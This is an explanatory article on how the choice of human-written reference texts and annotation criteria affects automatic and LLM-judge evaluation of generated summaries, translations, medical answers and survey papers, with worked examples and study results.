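# Gold-standard references for evaluating generated text: how the choice of human-written references and annotation criteria affects reliability

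## What is a gold-standard reference, and how is it used to judge generated text?

A gold-standard reference is a text that evaluators treat as correct when they judge another text, usually a machine-generated one. According to Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025) in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, evaluators usually trust the reference because people wrote or checked it. Researchers in machine translation and automatic summarization built their standard measures around such texts in the early 2000s. Researchers now also use such references to judge much longer writing, including survey papers, which review the literature on a topic.

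A sentence typically has many "perfect" translations that differ in word choice and word order, as Papineni and colleagues (2002) pointed out in *BLEU*, so a program's translation can't be checked against a single right answer the way long division can. The writer of a survey paper has even more freedom, choosing which work to include, what to put first, and whom to criticize. Readers can still tell a good text from a bad one, so the obvious way to judge generated text is to ask them, but this is slow. Papineni and colleagues described developers who changed their translation programs every day and could wait weeks or months for human evaluations. For summaries, Lin (2004) estimated in *ROUGE* that even a simple large-scale evaluation would take more than 3,000 hours of human effort.

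Once someone has written a reference text, a program can compare any number of outputs with it with almost no additional work. This comparison assumes that a text which resembles good human writing is itself good. Ito and colleagues call similarity a proxy for quality.

### Four uses of human work

A "system" here is any program that generates the texts being evaluated, now usually a language model with search and planning steps around it. Suppose a system has written a survey paper on lithium-ion battery recycling, and three specialists published a survey of the same field last year. How might an evaluator use human work to judge the system's survey?

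She could treat the specialists' survey as a text to match and have a program score the generated survey higher the more words and phrases the two share. She could instead check how many of the papers the specialists cited also appear in the generated survey's bibliography. If they cited 120 papers and it cites 30 of those, it has found a quarter. She could give a judge the specialists' survey, either as an example of good work or as the level to reach, and ask how close the generated one comes. Or she could set the specialists' survey aside and ask battery researchers to rate a batch of generated surveys. Their ratings then become the standard for an automatic score, which passes if it ranks the batch roughly as the researchers did.

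These uses can lead to different verdicts on the same text. Suppose the machine's survey spends a third of its length on repairing old cathodes instead of melting them down, while the specialists gave repair one paragraph. The generated survey then has less word overlap with theirs, and it probably recovers less of their bibliography because papers on cathode repair crowd out others. A judge comparing it with the human survey might mark the emphasis as a fault, though the battery researchers might think it the best part.

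Most survey-writing systems find papers, make an outline and then write the sections, as a person would. AutoSurvey, as *DeepSurvey-Bench* (2026) describes it, retrieves literature, builds a detailed outline from it, has several language models write chapters in parallel and then joins them. SurveyForge bases its outline partly on the logical structure of human-written outlines. The system in *SurveyWeave* (2026) drafts several outlines, each organizing the field along a different dimension, and compares them before choosing one. This comparison is needed because a field has several defensible outlines, which also makes survey papers a hard test for reference texts, since a human survey contains only one of those outlines. *SurGE* (Su, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collected 205 human-written computer science surveys, which average about 43 headings and 66 citations, and another competent author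 might have chosen many of those differently.

*SurGE*, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring), uses human work in all four ways. Su and colleagues report the word overlap between generated and human surveys, but exclude it from the official scores because it misses meaning and logical flow. They measure how much of the human survey's bibliography each system recovers. They give a language model the headings of both surveys and have it score how well the two sets correspond. They also ask doctoral researchers to rank sets of four anonymous surveys, three written by machines and one by humans, and check whether the automatic scores produce the same order.

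### Counting shared words

A reference-based metric is a score for the similarity between a generated text and one or more reference texts. ROUGE, which Lin designed for summaries, shows how simple such a score can be. It counts n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words:

ROUGE-N = (n-grams of the reference that also occur in the generated text) ÷ (all n-grams of the reference)

Take this sentence from the specialists' survey as the reference:

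> Recycling old batteries costs more than mining new metal.

The machine's survey has this instead:

> It is cheaper to dig up fresh ore than to reprocess spent cells.

Only one of the reference's nine words, "than", appears in the machine's sentence, so ROUGE-1, which measures single-word matches, is 1/9, or about 0.11. None of the reference's eight word pairs appears, so ROUGE-2 is zero. Yet most readers would accept the machine's sentence as a fair paraphrase. Now suppose a rival system contradicts the reference by writing "Recycling old batteries costs less than mining new metal." That sentence matches eight of the nine words and six of the eight pairs, so its ROUGE-1 is 0.89 and its ROUGE-2 is 0.75.

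Lin gives a similar example. With "police killed the gunman" as the reference, "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE-2 score, because each shares only the word pair "the gunman" with the reference. A variant, ROUGE-L, looks for the longest series of words that appears in both sentences in the same order, with or without gaps. It gives the first sentence 0.75 and the second 0.5. ROUGE-L does not help with the battery example, where the false sentence keeps eight of nine words in their original order.

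BLEU, the slightly older metric for translation, instead measures the share of the generated text's n-grams, up to four words long, that occur in a reference, and it lowers the score of outputs that are too short. Papineni and colleagues did not expect the score to be right for every sentence. If all the references use "economy of East Asia", a translation with the fluent "East Asian economy" loses points. They argued that such accidents cancel out over a collection of texts, provided that the metric treats all systems alike and the references come from translators with different styles.

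That is a reasonable defense of using BLEU to rank systems, but the score itself means little. In their test, the same translations by a human translator scored 0.26 against two references and 0.35 against four, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Later metrics compare meanings instead of spellings. BERTScore, for example, turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects its context, then measures how close the two texts' lists are, so "mining" and "dig up" can count as near matches. In *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) find that such metrics handle varied wording better than ROUGE or BLEU but can rate sentences with opposite meanings as similar, so the battery sentence with "less" in it would probably still score well.

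### Asking a language model

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that evaluators prompt to score or compare texts. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual prompt as an instruction followed by a criterion, perhaps with a definition and some examples. The judge may score one text at a time, choose between two or rank a list. Some evaluators also include a human-written text in the prompt to show what an ideal answer looks like, and this text serves as a reference.

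The criteria often come as a rubric, a written set of qualities with a description of what earns each score. For critical analysis in the battery survey, a rubric might give 1 to a text that lists recycling methods one after another, 3 to a text that compares their costs and yields, and 5 to a text that also explains why published cost estimates disagree. Human annotators and LLM judges can use the same rubric. For *DeepSurvey-Bench*, two doctoral students and an experienced researcher scored 40 generated surveys on the five-point rubric the LLM judges had used, and their scores broadly supported the main conclusions drawn from the LLM scores.

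A capable model is unlikely to mark down the sentence about fresh ore just because the specialists used other words. But LLM judges have their own weaknesses, and Oliva and colleagues list several. A change in the prompt can change the score even when the quality being judged stays the same, and long or polished answers can score well even when their facts are wrong.

### Testing the score itself

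Researchers test a metric or a judge mostly by checking whether it ranks texts as people do. The usual measure is a rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Kendall's tau, a common version, takes the number of pairs of items on which two rankings agree, subtracts the number on which they disagree, and divides the result by the total number of pairs. For example, four surveys make six pairs. If the experts' order is A, B, C, D and the metric's is A, B, D, C, the rankings agree on five pairs and disagree on one, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

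In the test that Su and colleagues ran, tau between the experts' rankings and the automatic score for structure was 0.805. Without the human survey, when only the three machine texts remained, it fell to 0.610. Simple arithmetic accounts for the gap. Three of the six pairs set the human survey against a machine's. If experts and metric agree on all three of those and reach 0.610 on the rest, the total is (3 + 3 × 0.610)/6, which is 0.805. (The score for content works out the same way, at 0.594 without the human survey and 0.797 with it.)

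The higher figure therefore seems to reflect how easy it was to rank human surveys above these particular machine-written ones. This was even easier for structure, because that score measures similarity to the human survey's headings, which necessarily match themselves. The 0.610 is the relevant figure for judging whether the score can distinguish between two systems.

Correlation with human rankings is evidence about validity, which people easily confuse with reliability. In text evaluation, reliability is how far a measurement gives the same result with other annotators, references or judges. Evaluators express reliability between annotators in agreement coefficients, which correct for agreement by chance. Validity is how far the measurement captures the quality that evaluators want to measure. A bathroom scale that always shows two kilos too many is reliable but not valid. Similarly, ROUGE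 gives the good paraphrase about fresh ore the same score of 0.11 every time, but that low score doesn't reflect the paraphrase's quality.

Chehbouni and colleagues draw on measurement theory, the part of social science that deals with turning abstract concepts into numbers. In this theory, validity applies to how a score is interpreted in a particular setting, so a test that is valid in one setting may not be valid in another. A judge that ranks news summaries well may rank survey papers poorly, so someone has to check how well it performs on them.

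Lin tested ROUGE against scores that people had given to machine summaries at the Document Understanding Conference, a large evaluation of summarization programs. Those people scored each machine summary by how much of a human-written summary it covered, and they used only one human summary even where several were available. ROUGE's scores therefore agreed with human scores that were also based on comparison with a reference.

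### What evaluators use in practice

*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 95% used automatic metrics, which include ROUGE and BLEU as well as some scores that need no reference. The share of papers using LLM judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, when it overtook the share using human evaluation, which had fallen from 51% to 43%.

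Researchers have adopted LLM judges faster than they have validated them. Of the 679 papers that used an LLM judge, 254 compared its scores with human ones. Yang and colleagues examined a sample of these comparisons and found fairly high correlations for overall quality, but median correlations near or below 0.4 for single qualities such as fluency and coherence. These results give some support for using an LLM judge to decide which of two texts is better overall, but much less for using one to identify what is wrong with a text.

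Older metrics are still widely used. *References Matter* (2025) reports that 79% of recent summarization papers at three conferences used ROUGE and 44% used BERTScore, while evaluators who used LLM judges mostly gave them no reference. Yang and colleagues attribute the continued use of word-overlap metrics partly to datasets, which typically supply one human text per item and so make overlap quick to compute. They also had two annotators check whether 50 papers stated what quality each metric was supposed to measure. The annotators agreed that the papers did so for 21% of the metrics. Without such a statement, it is hard even to discuss whether a metric is valid.

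*SurveyAgent-HKA* (2026) compares generated surveys with human-written ones expressly to avoid the possible biases of LLM judges. *SurveyWeave*, from two months later, argues that comparison with a single human survey rewards similarity to that survey instead of quality, but acknowledges that coverage and novelty are hard to assess without one. How much this objection matters depends on how much the scores change when another competent survey is used as the reference.

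## How much does the verdict change when another human-written reference is used?

The best evidence comes from summaries, which are short enough for several people to write one for the same article. *References Matter* uses three datasets with multiple human summaries per text. SummEval has 100 news articles with eleven summaries each, one from the news website and ten by crowd workers. GUMSum has 48 documents from twelve genres with five summaries each, written under fairly strict guidelines. DUC2004 has 489 news articles, most of them with four summaries of at most 75 characters, about the length of a headline.

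The researchers first scored each human summary against the other human summaries of the same document, as if a system had written it. A text good enough to serve as a gold standard should do well on this test. The average ROUGE-L score, out of 100, was 28.5 on SummEval, 27.5 on GUMSum and 24.9 on DUC2004, so people who summarize the same document share rather little wording.

The human summaries also varied widely in score. For a typical SummEval article, the best scored about 35 ROUGE-1 points higher than the worst. The best and worst machine summaries were less than 20 points apart, even though there were 20 systems and only eleven people, and a larger group would normally have a wider range. The comparison is rough, because each human summary was scored against ten references and each machine summary against eleven, but it suggests that an article's score can depend more on who wrote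 the reference than on which system wrote the summary.

### Ranking systems with different references

Benchmarks average scores over many documents, which cancels some of this variation. To find out how much survives, the researchers picked one human summary at random for every document, scored all the systems against that selection and ranked them. They did this 100 times and compared the rankings with each other using Kendall's tau. If the choice of reference made no difference, every tau would be 1. The averages were:

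| Metric | SummEval (20 systems) | GUMSum (4 systems) | DUC2004 (4 systems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| METEOR | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| BERTScore | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| BLEURT | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

METEOR is a word-matching metric that also accepts synonyms and different forms of a word. BLEURT is a language model trained on human ratings.

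When two rankings of the twenty systems used different references, they typically disagreed on about a quarter of the 190 pairs of systems with ROUGE-1 on SummEval, and on about one in fourteen with BLEURT. Some rankings disagreed much more than average. Two of the BLEU rankings had a tau of −0.27, so they disagreed on more pairs than they agreed on, even though any evaluator would have accepted the references used for both.

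The GUMSum and DUC2004 columns need care because four systems make only six pairs. With all the references in use, the four systems' BERTScores on GUMSum lie between 90.17 and 90.40, so there is hardly an order to recover, and BERTScore looks almost random. On DUC2004, the ROUGE-1 scores run from 37 to 48, and nearly every draw gave the same ranking. *References Matter* suggests that DUC2004 is stable because its summaries are so short. The wide gaps between systems and the larger number of documents probably help too. If so, changing the reference does the most damage when systems are close in quality, which is when developers most need a metric.

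None of this evidence comes directly from survey papers, but there are reasons to expect the verdict to change more for them. Some survey benchmarks average over only 20 to 40 topics, and two surveys of the same field can differ in scope and argument as well as in wording.

### Earlier evidence from translation

Translation researchers ran into the problem earlier. In *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) studied 22 English-to-German systems from WMT 2019, a yearly conference that compares translation systems and has people rate their output. They paid for a second professional translation of the test sentences, then asked linguists to paraphrase both translations as much as possible without changing the meaning, giving them four references for each sentence.

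BLEU's tau with the human ratings was 0.72 with the original reference, 0.76 with the new translation, and 0.79 and 0.77 with the two paraphrases. Going from 0.72 to 0.79 puts about eight more of the 231 pairs of systems in the right order. Many of those pairs set a good system against a bad one, which BLEU orders correctly with almost any reference, so the difference is easier to see among the seven best systems. Human raters put Facebook's system first. BLEU ranked it sixth of the seven with the original reference, at 43.6, but first with the paraphrase of that reference, at 15.1. The other six then followed in the raters' order, apart from two ties.

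Freitag and colleagues attribute this to translators' tendency to keep the sentence structure of the original, which leaves a recognizable style called translationese. A system that also translates phrase by phrase then gets many matches for its style. The four-word sequence that most often matched the standard reference, counting punctuation as words, was the German for "he said" between a comma and a period, with 28 matches. With the paraphrased reference, the most frequent matches were sequences such as "Wheeling, West Virginia", with three. The paraphrase produces far fewer matches, but they are better evidence of whether the translation got the content right.

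They also tested three systems that differed in how natural their German was. Human raters scored them 84.5, 86.1 and 87.8 out of 100. With the original reference, the lowest-rated system got the highest BLEU score, 39.4 against 34.6 and 37.9 for the other two. With the paraphrase, the scores were 12.5, 12.7 and 12.9, which matches the raters' order, though such small gaps may partly reflect chance. The large error with the original reference led Freitag and colleagues to ask whether the field had discarded methods that improved translation.

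*Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation* (2020) tuned one system twice, once for BLEU against standard references and once for BLEU against paraphrased ones. The second version scored 5.2 points lower on standard BLEU, but people rated its quality higher (4.72 against 4.27), so a developer choosing by standard BLEU would have kept the lower-rated version.

The highest-quality translation does not always make the best reference. Freitag and colleagues' raters considered the paraphrases slightly less accurate than the ordinary translations, yet the paraphrases worked better as references for ranking systems. Zouhar and Bojar (2024), in *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, found a similar mismatch with four Czech translations of the same English news. Two came from ordinary agencies, one from a high-quality agency and one from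 academic specialists in translation. The systems' average BLEU ranged from 24.2 to 37.1 depending only on which translation served as the reference. Six metrics agreed best with human ratings when they used the high-quality agency's translation. The specialists' version, which cost the most, came second. The lowest-quality agency translation, much of which was edited output from one of the systems under test, came last.

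Zouhar and Bojar think this happened because the specialists restructured sentences to make the Czech more natural, leaving fewer words for the metrics to match. The German result, where restructuring helped, probably differs because Freitag and colleagues ranked whole systems on 1,997 sentences, while Zouhar and Bojar checked scores for single sentences. Three matches for "Wheeling, West Virginia" are useful in a total over a whole test set, but most individual sentences would have no such match.

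References can also contain mistakes. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, damaged good reference translations in seven ways and ranked nine systems again each time. Five kinds of damage, such as typing errors and reversed negations, hardly changed the rankings. Wrong names changed them more. Between one and three of the 36 pairs of systems switched places with two of the strongest current metrics, and up to eight did with chrF, which counts shared character sequences. Kim and colleagues also report that the wrong names raised chrF scores by 43 points on average. A wrong name should match fewer characters, so the chrF result is hard to interpret and the smaller figures are safer to rely on.

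### Do more references solve the problem?

The obvious remedy is to use several references, as Papineni and colleagues recommended for BLEU from the start. In *References Matter*, rankings generally became more stable as the number of references grew. With the usual rule of counting only the best match, however, ROUGE needed five to ten references per article to be as stable on SummEval as BERTScore was with one. Averaging over the references worked better than taking the best match. Part of the gain from adding references is an artifact of the test. SummEval has eleven human summaries per article, so any two sets of ten share at least nine and will produce similar rankings. Rankings based on two sets of ten written by twenty different people would probably agree less.

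For translation, Zouhar and Bojar found that metrics agreed better with human ratings as the number of references rose to about seven, after which the gains were negligible. Freitag and colleagues found no such benefit when they gave BLEU several references at once. Its tau was 0.75 with two ordinary translations and still 0.75 with two paraphrases added, but 0.79 with a single paraphrase alone. The ordinary translations shared the habits of translationese, so the second did little to correct the first. The paraphrases added few matches to those from the ordinary translations.

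Additional references help when their writers differ at random, but not when the writers share a bias. Suppose every published survey of battery recycling neglects cathode repair, perhaps because the writers trained in the same few laboratories. Scoring a generated survey against five of them would give a very stable result but still penalize the system for covering repair.

Another remedy is a metric that compares meaning. The table above supports this, particularly for BLEURT, and *References Matter* recommends such metrics wherever a dataset has only one reference, with METEOR as a substitute that needs less computation. But a stable metric is not necessarily valid. The metrics' scores correlated weakly or not at all with human ratings of individual summaries. BLEURT, the most stable metric, generally did worse than ROUGE on SummEval with a single reference. More references improved the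 correlations on SummEval, where this comparison covered only the 16 older systems. On GUMSum, where LLMs wrote all the summaries, more references made no difference or weakened the correlations slightly.

Translation researchers have also trained metrics that can work without a reference. Google's translation team chose a metric that works with or without one for the 2025 WMT evaluation because some language pairs had no references (*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, 2025). A version that always requires a reference did slightly better, so even strong metrics may still benefit from human translations.

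### References reworded by a language model

Human references are expensive, but a language model can reword an existing one for almost nothing. In *Not All Metrics Are Guilty*, Tang, Lu and colleagues (2023) used ten instructions, such as changing the order, sentence structure or level of formality, to have a model produce ten rewordings of each reference, which they added to the original. In one of their examples, a good translation of a sentence about favorite fruits had a BLEU score of 0.014 against the original reference alone and 0.251 against the original plus three rewordings.

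Tang and colleagues measured how often a metric put two WMT 2022 translation systems in the same order as human raters did. With reworded references added, agreement rose from 71.5% to 77.7% of pairs for BLEU and from 77.4% to 82.1% for BERTScore. The strongest metrics gained little. COMET, which is trained on human ratings, rose from 82.8% to 83.9%, and BLEURT stayed at 84.7%. Two metrics that use an LLM to produce a score also improved. Counting only the closest reference worked best, because averaging let poor rewordings distort the scores, and they estimate that using more than 20 references per text would not be worthwhile. *Towards Multiple References Era* (2023) also reports much better agreement with human ratings from machine-made references. It warns that a system can get an undeserved score if the test references leaked into its training data. Using several references reduced this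 problem much more for word-overlap metrics than for metrics based on neural networks.

Tang and colleagues warn that the method may fail in fields such as finance and biomedicine, because rewording a technical term can change what a sentence claims. Machine-written text also varies less than human-written text. In *References Matter*, summaries of the same document by four different LLMs resembled each other more than summaries by different people did, especially in meaning and sentence structure.

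Rewording a reference has a more basic limitation for survey papers, because two good surveys differ mainly in which papers they discuss and how they interpret them. Tang and colleagues asked their model to keep the meaning of the reference, which is right for a translation, where only the wording can vary. Ten rewordings of the specialists' battery survey would make the score less sensitive to the specialists' vocabulary, but they would all repeat the specialists' choices, such as giving cathode repair one paragraph. A reference with different choices has to be written by someone who reads the literature independently.

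### Showing the human survey to an LLM judge

Some survey benchmarks put a human-written survey in an LLM judge's prompt, although such a judge might depend less on any particular reference than a metric that counts matching words. *SurveyEval* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for 38 topics in computer science and other sciences. Zhao and colleagues argue that a judge with only a rubric gives nearly every survey a high mark, and that a good human example makes it stricter about shallow content and more sensitive to argument and evidence. Their scores are spread out, with system averages in computer science ranging from 2.53 to 4.14 out of 5. But they report neither scores from the same judge without the human survey nor agreement with human raters, so their results can't show that the human survey caused the spread or made the scores more accurate. They leave the human example out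 when judging outlines because they consider comparing a short outline with one exemplar too rigid.

The missing comparison appears in an earlier benchmark. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SurveyBench*, had four systems write surveys on 20 computer science topics and scored them both with and without a human survey in the prompt. With it, the judge compared the two documents, and the human survey counted as a 5 by definition. Without it, the judge scored the human surveys too, once as whole documents and once chapter by chapter. The average scores for content were:

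| Author of the survey | Human survey in prompt | No human survey, whole document | No human survey, by chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4.42 | 4.97 | 4.81 |
| LLM×MapReduce-V2 | 4.20 | 5.00 | 4.97 |
| AutoSurvey | 4.03 | 5.00 | 4.96 |
| SurveyForge | 4.03 | 5.00 | 4.98 |
| Human authors | 5 (fixed) | 4.94 | 4.67 |

Zhao and colleagues seem to be right about the judge's leniency. Without a human survey in the prompt, it gave almost everything full marks, and three of the systems differed by only hundredths of a point. Adding a human survey widened the gap between the best and worst systems from 0.03 to 0.39.

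The order changed as well. OpenAI Deep Research, a general research tool, had the best content when the judge saw a human survey and the worst of the four systems when it didn't. For outlines the choice mattered less, and the same tool came last either way. The human authors moved furthest. Without a reference they came last in content, and with one they came first, but only because Sun and colleagues had fixed their score at 5. A generated survey can at best tie with the human one in that setup. The results with a reference therefore can't be evidence that human surveys are better, because the scoring rule assumes it. Nor does the wider spread show that the judge has become more accurate. It might be rewarding surveys for resembling the example. (Sun and colleagues also test the surveys with quizzes, which don't rely on this comparison.)

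These results compare using one human survey with using none. Neither benchmark measures how the verdict changes with a different human survey, because both use only one per topic.

Experiments with shorter texts give some indication. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) asked five LLM judges to score several thousand answers from 1 to 5, first with only a rubric and then with a reference answer labeled with full marks. Adding the reference changed between 35% and 49% of the scores, depending on the judge and the dataset. It also brought the scores closer to human ratings, a comparison that the survey benchmarks lack. When weaker references, labeled with marks from 1 to 4, replaced the full-mark one, three of the judges tended to give scores close to the reference's mark. The choice of reference can therefore shift an LLM judge's scores considerably,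 at least when the references differ in quality and are labeled accordingly. Swapping two equally good surveys, both labeled as a 5, would probably have a smaller effect.

LLM judges don't always follow the reference, though. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the correct answers to factual questions with wrong ones and had LLM judges grade against those. The judges often rejected answers that matched the wrong reference, apparently because they relied on what they had learned in training. This might protect a survey evaluation from a reference with an obvious factual error. It would probably help less when two competent reference surveys differ in emphasis, because neither would contradict what the judge had learned.

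A simple, direct test would be to score the same generated surveys twice, with a different human survey of the topic in the prompt each time, and calculate tau between the two rankings. Human surveys should not be scarce in computer science, where Sun and colleagues collected 4,947 while preparing a benchmark that uses 20.

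## Are expert-written texts better than the machine texts they are used to judge?

Similarity to a reference is a sensible proxy for quality only when the reference is the better text. A similarity score is highest when a system reproduces the reference exactly, so a system that writes something better than the reference scores lower, as does one that writes something worse.

Suppose the specialists' survey of battery recycling contains this sentence:

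> Recycling plants recover about half of the lithium.

That was true of the plants the specialists knew, but suppose that new ones recover nearly all of it. Three systems cover the same point:

| System | Sentence | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Recycling plants recover some of the lithium. | 0.75 |
| B | Recycling plants recover half of the lithium. | 0.88 |
| C | Older plants recover half of the lithium, but newer ones recover nearly all. | 0.75 |

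System A's output is vague and system C's contains information missing from the specialists' reference, yet they get the same score because each shares six of the reference's eight words. A developer who improved B until it wrote like C would see the score fall and might undo the improvement. A metric that compares meanings has a similar problem, since nothing in the reference corresponds to the second half of C's sentence.

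An LLM judge could in principle recognize C as the best of the three, but some benchmarks rule this out. *SurveyBench* gives the human survey full marks by definition, and *DeepSurvey-Bench* treats human surveys as an upper bound. These rules do no harm as long as the human surveys are better. To check this, evaluators have to put the reference among the systems' outputs and have people rate them all without knowing which is which.

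### Summaries

*References Matter* includes a test of this kind. Three master's students in computational linguistics rated the five human summaries of each GUMSum document and four by language models, in random order and without names. They gave each summary 1 to 5 points for coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance, and also picked the best and the worst of the nine. These were the averages:

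| Author of the summary | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Picked as best | Picked as worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 4.75 | 4.48 | 4.82 | 4.26 | 17% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.42 | 4.61 | 4.74 | 4.07 | 11% | 12% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 4.66 | 4.33 | 4.68 | 4.23 | 16% | 12% |
| Llama 3 (3B) | 4.71 | 4.14 | 4.78 | 4.09 | 12% | 20% |
| People (average per summary) | 4.54 | 4.48 | 4.70 | 4.22 | 9% | 10% |

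Only Claude 3.5 clearly scored higher than the human summaries, tying with them on consistency and beating them on every other criterion. If the four criteria count equally, the other three models come out very slightly below the human average, although the researchers conclude that the models' summaries typically scored higher than the human ones. The human summaries also varied in quality. Each had a 9% chance of being the students' favorite, so one of the five was the favorite in about 45% of cases. A benchmark would have a much stronger reference if it could find the best human summary of each document instead of taking whichever one it has.

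Still, a randomly chosen human summary was no better than the output of these models, all from 2024 and two of them small. Current models would probably do better. The lack of a human advantage may also help explain why the metrics' scores were so weakly related to human ratings on GUMSum. When a system writes about as well as the person who wrote the reference, its distance from the reference mostly reflects different choices of words and content.

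### Translations

The organizers of WMT, the yearly translation evaluation, have people rate the human reference alongside the systems' translations. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the human translation reached the winning group for only six of 15 language pairs. For the other nine, raters scored at least one system reliably higher. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came out ahead of the other systems for 14 pairs. Easy texts probably don't explain these results, because the organizers used a program to select news articles, social media posts and speech that looked hard to translate.

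How people rate the translations may matter more. For 13 of these 15 pairs, annotators marked errors and then gave an overall score from 0 to 100, a protocol called Error Span Annotation. Its guidelines tie the score to how much of the meaning the translation preserves. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) argue that this favors accuracy over fluency and that annotators work too fast to notice subtle errors. They had 13 professional translators reassess a sample of the English-to-Russian translations from WMT 2024, covering the human reference and the seven best systems.

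The translators spent a median of 6.3 minutes on each system's version of a passage, compared with 34 seconds in the original evaluation, and marked about seven times as many errors. They found 90% of the errors that the original annotators had marked, while the original annotators had found only 21% of the errors the translators marked.

They also scored accuracy and fluency separately, with different winners. For accuracy, the best system, from the company Dubformer, got 83.7, Claude 3.5 got 82.4, and the human translation got 80.8. For fluency, the human translation came first with 87.1. Dubformer's system followed with 84.1, and Claude 3.5 got 78.8. Averaging the two scores puts the human translation and Dubformer's system nearly level, at about 83.9 each. Counting errors instead, with major ones given five times the weight of minor ones, puts Dubformer's system first and the human translation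 third.

So it depends on the criterion whether machines had overtaken the reference. This Russian translation was still a good standard for natural prose, but a system that matched it in accuracy would have fallen short of what the best systems could already do. (Most of the researchers work at Yandex, whose own system was in the comparison. It came fifth on the average score, so they don't seem to have favored it.)

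The result concerns one language pair and one human translation, which is not necessarily the best available. Zouhar and Bojar's four Czech translations of the same news differed a great deal in quality, so beating "the human reference" shows only that a system did better than the translator the organizers hired.

### Medical answers

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) scores answers to medical questions against criteria rather than a reference answer. OpenAI worked with 262 doctors to create 5,000 conversations with about 48,000 criteria, and GPT-4.1 checks which ones an answer meets. OpenAI also had doctors answer the questions, so their answers can be scored in the same way as a model's.

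*OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, from The Decoder, describes two rounds of comparison between doctors' answers and models' answers. In the first, with models from September 2024, answers doctors wrote unaided scored lowest, but doctors who edited a model's answer were able to improve it. By April 2025, unedited answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than the doctors' answers.

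The first round shows that having expert knowledge is different from writing a good answer, though the phrase "expert-written" implies both. The doctors wrote worse answers than the models did, at least by these criteria, yet they could see what was wrong with the models' answers. They had knowledge that the models lacked but didn't convey it when they wrote from scratch. The best reference available in September 2024 would have been a model's answer corrected by a doctor.

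There are reasons to discount the doctors' low scores somewhat. OpenAI points out that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies. A long list of scoring points probably also rewards thorough answers over the short ones a busy doctor would give. GPT-4.1 was both the grader and one of the models being graded, although OpenAI found that it agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other.

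HealthBench Professional, a harder version from 2026, addresses the objection that the doctors were in a hurry. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* that doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, while GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's product for clinicians and 48.1 on its own. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was level with the doctors at 43.8, and xAI's Grok 4.2 was below them at 36.1. About a third of the examples came from doctors who were deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses, which should have made the test harder for models than for people. But OpenAI built the benchmark and tested its own models on it, as Becker's notes in *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, so the gap between 43.7 and 59.0 may partly reflect OpenAI's idea of a good answer. Even so, it would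 be hard to defend treating the doctors' answers as the ideal for a model to approach.

### Survey papers

Human-written surveys have done better, at least against older systems. For *SurveyAgent-HKA*, five PhD students in computer science compared ten generated surveys with published human surveys on the same topics, after the researchers had removed all identifying information. Each student had at least two peer-reviewed publications and judged topics in or near their own field. The students judged coverage, structure and relevance, and the human surveys had a clear advantage.

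The researchers give the students' reasons for five of the ten pairs, and the human survey won four of those five. One student wrote that the human survey analyzed trends while the generated one only listed related work. Another noticed that a generated survey on information retrieval had no discussion of future work and little on ranking, which is central to that subject. The generated survey won the pair on making language models faster, where the student found the human survey's structure too flat and its definitions unclear.

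The students complained mostly about missing analysis and comparison, although the evaluation had no criterion for either. The researchers found similar problems when they counted the remaining faults. The most frequent was too little discussion of open problems (16 cases), followed by too little comparison between papers (14), missing topics (13) and missing key references (12). The human surveys' lead may therefore have been larger than the scores for coverage, structure and relevance could show.

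Besides the small number of surveys, there are two reasons for caution. First, one student remarked that a generated survey showed clear signs of AI writing, so removing the names did not fully hide which texts were generated, and a dislike of machine prose could have influenced the verdict. Second, the system ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, small models from 2024, and produced a survey in about 24 minutes for less than two dollars. The human surveys beat that system, but the test does not show that they would beat a current one with a larger budget.

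Human professionals' lead over machines can shrink quickly. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent managed this on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The professional's work was still better on most projects, so it remains a useful standard there. Many of the projects involve design or other work that isn't prose, so the figures don't carry over to survey papers. But a human lead can evidently shrink a lot in about a year, so benchmark designers who rely on one should repeat the comparison when new systems appear.

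### Do LLM judges favor machine prose?

Expert ratings of whole surveys are expensive, so some researchers have an LLM judge score the human-written surveys too. This works only if the judge treats human and machine prose alike. *SurveyBench* gives some reason to doubt that it does, since its judge ranked the human-written surveys last for content when its prompt included no human-written example.

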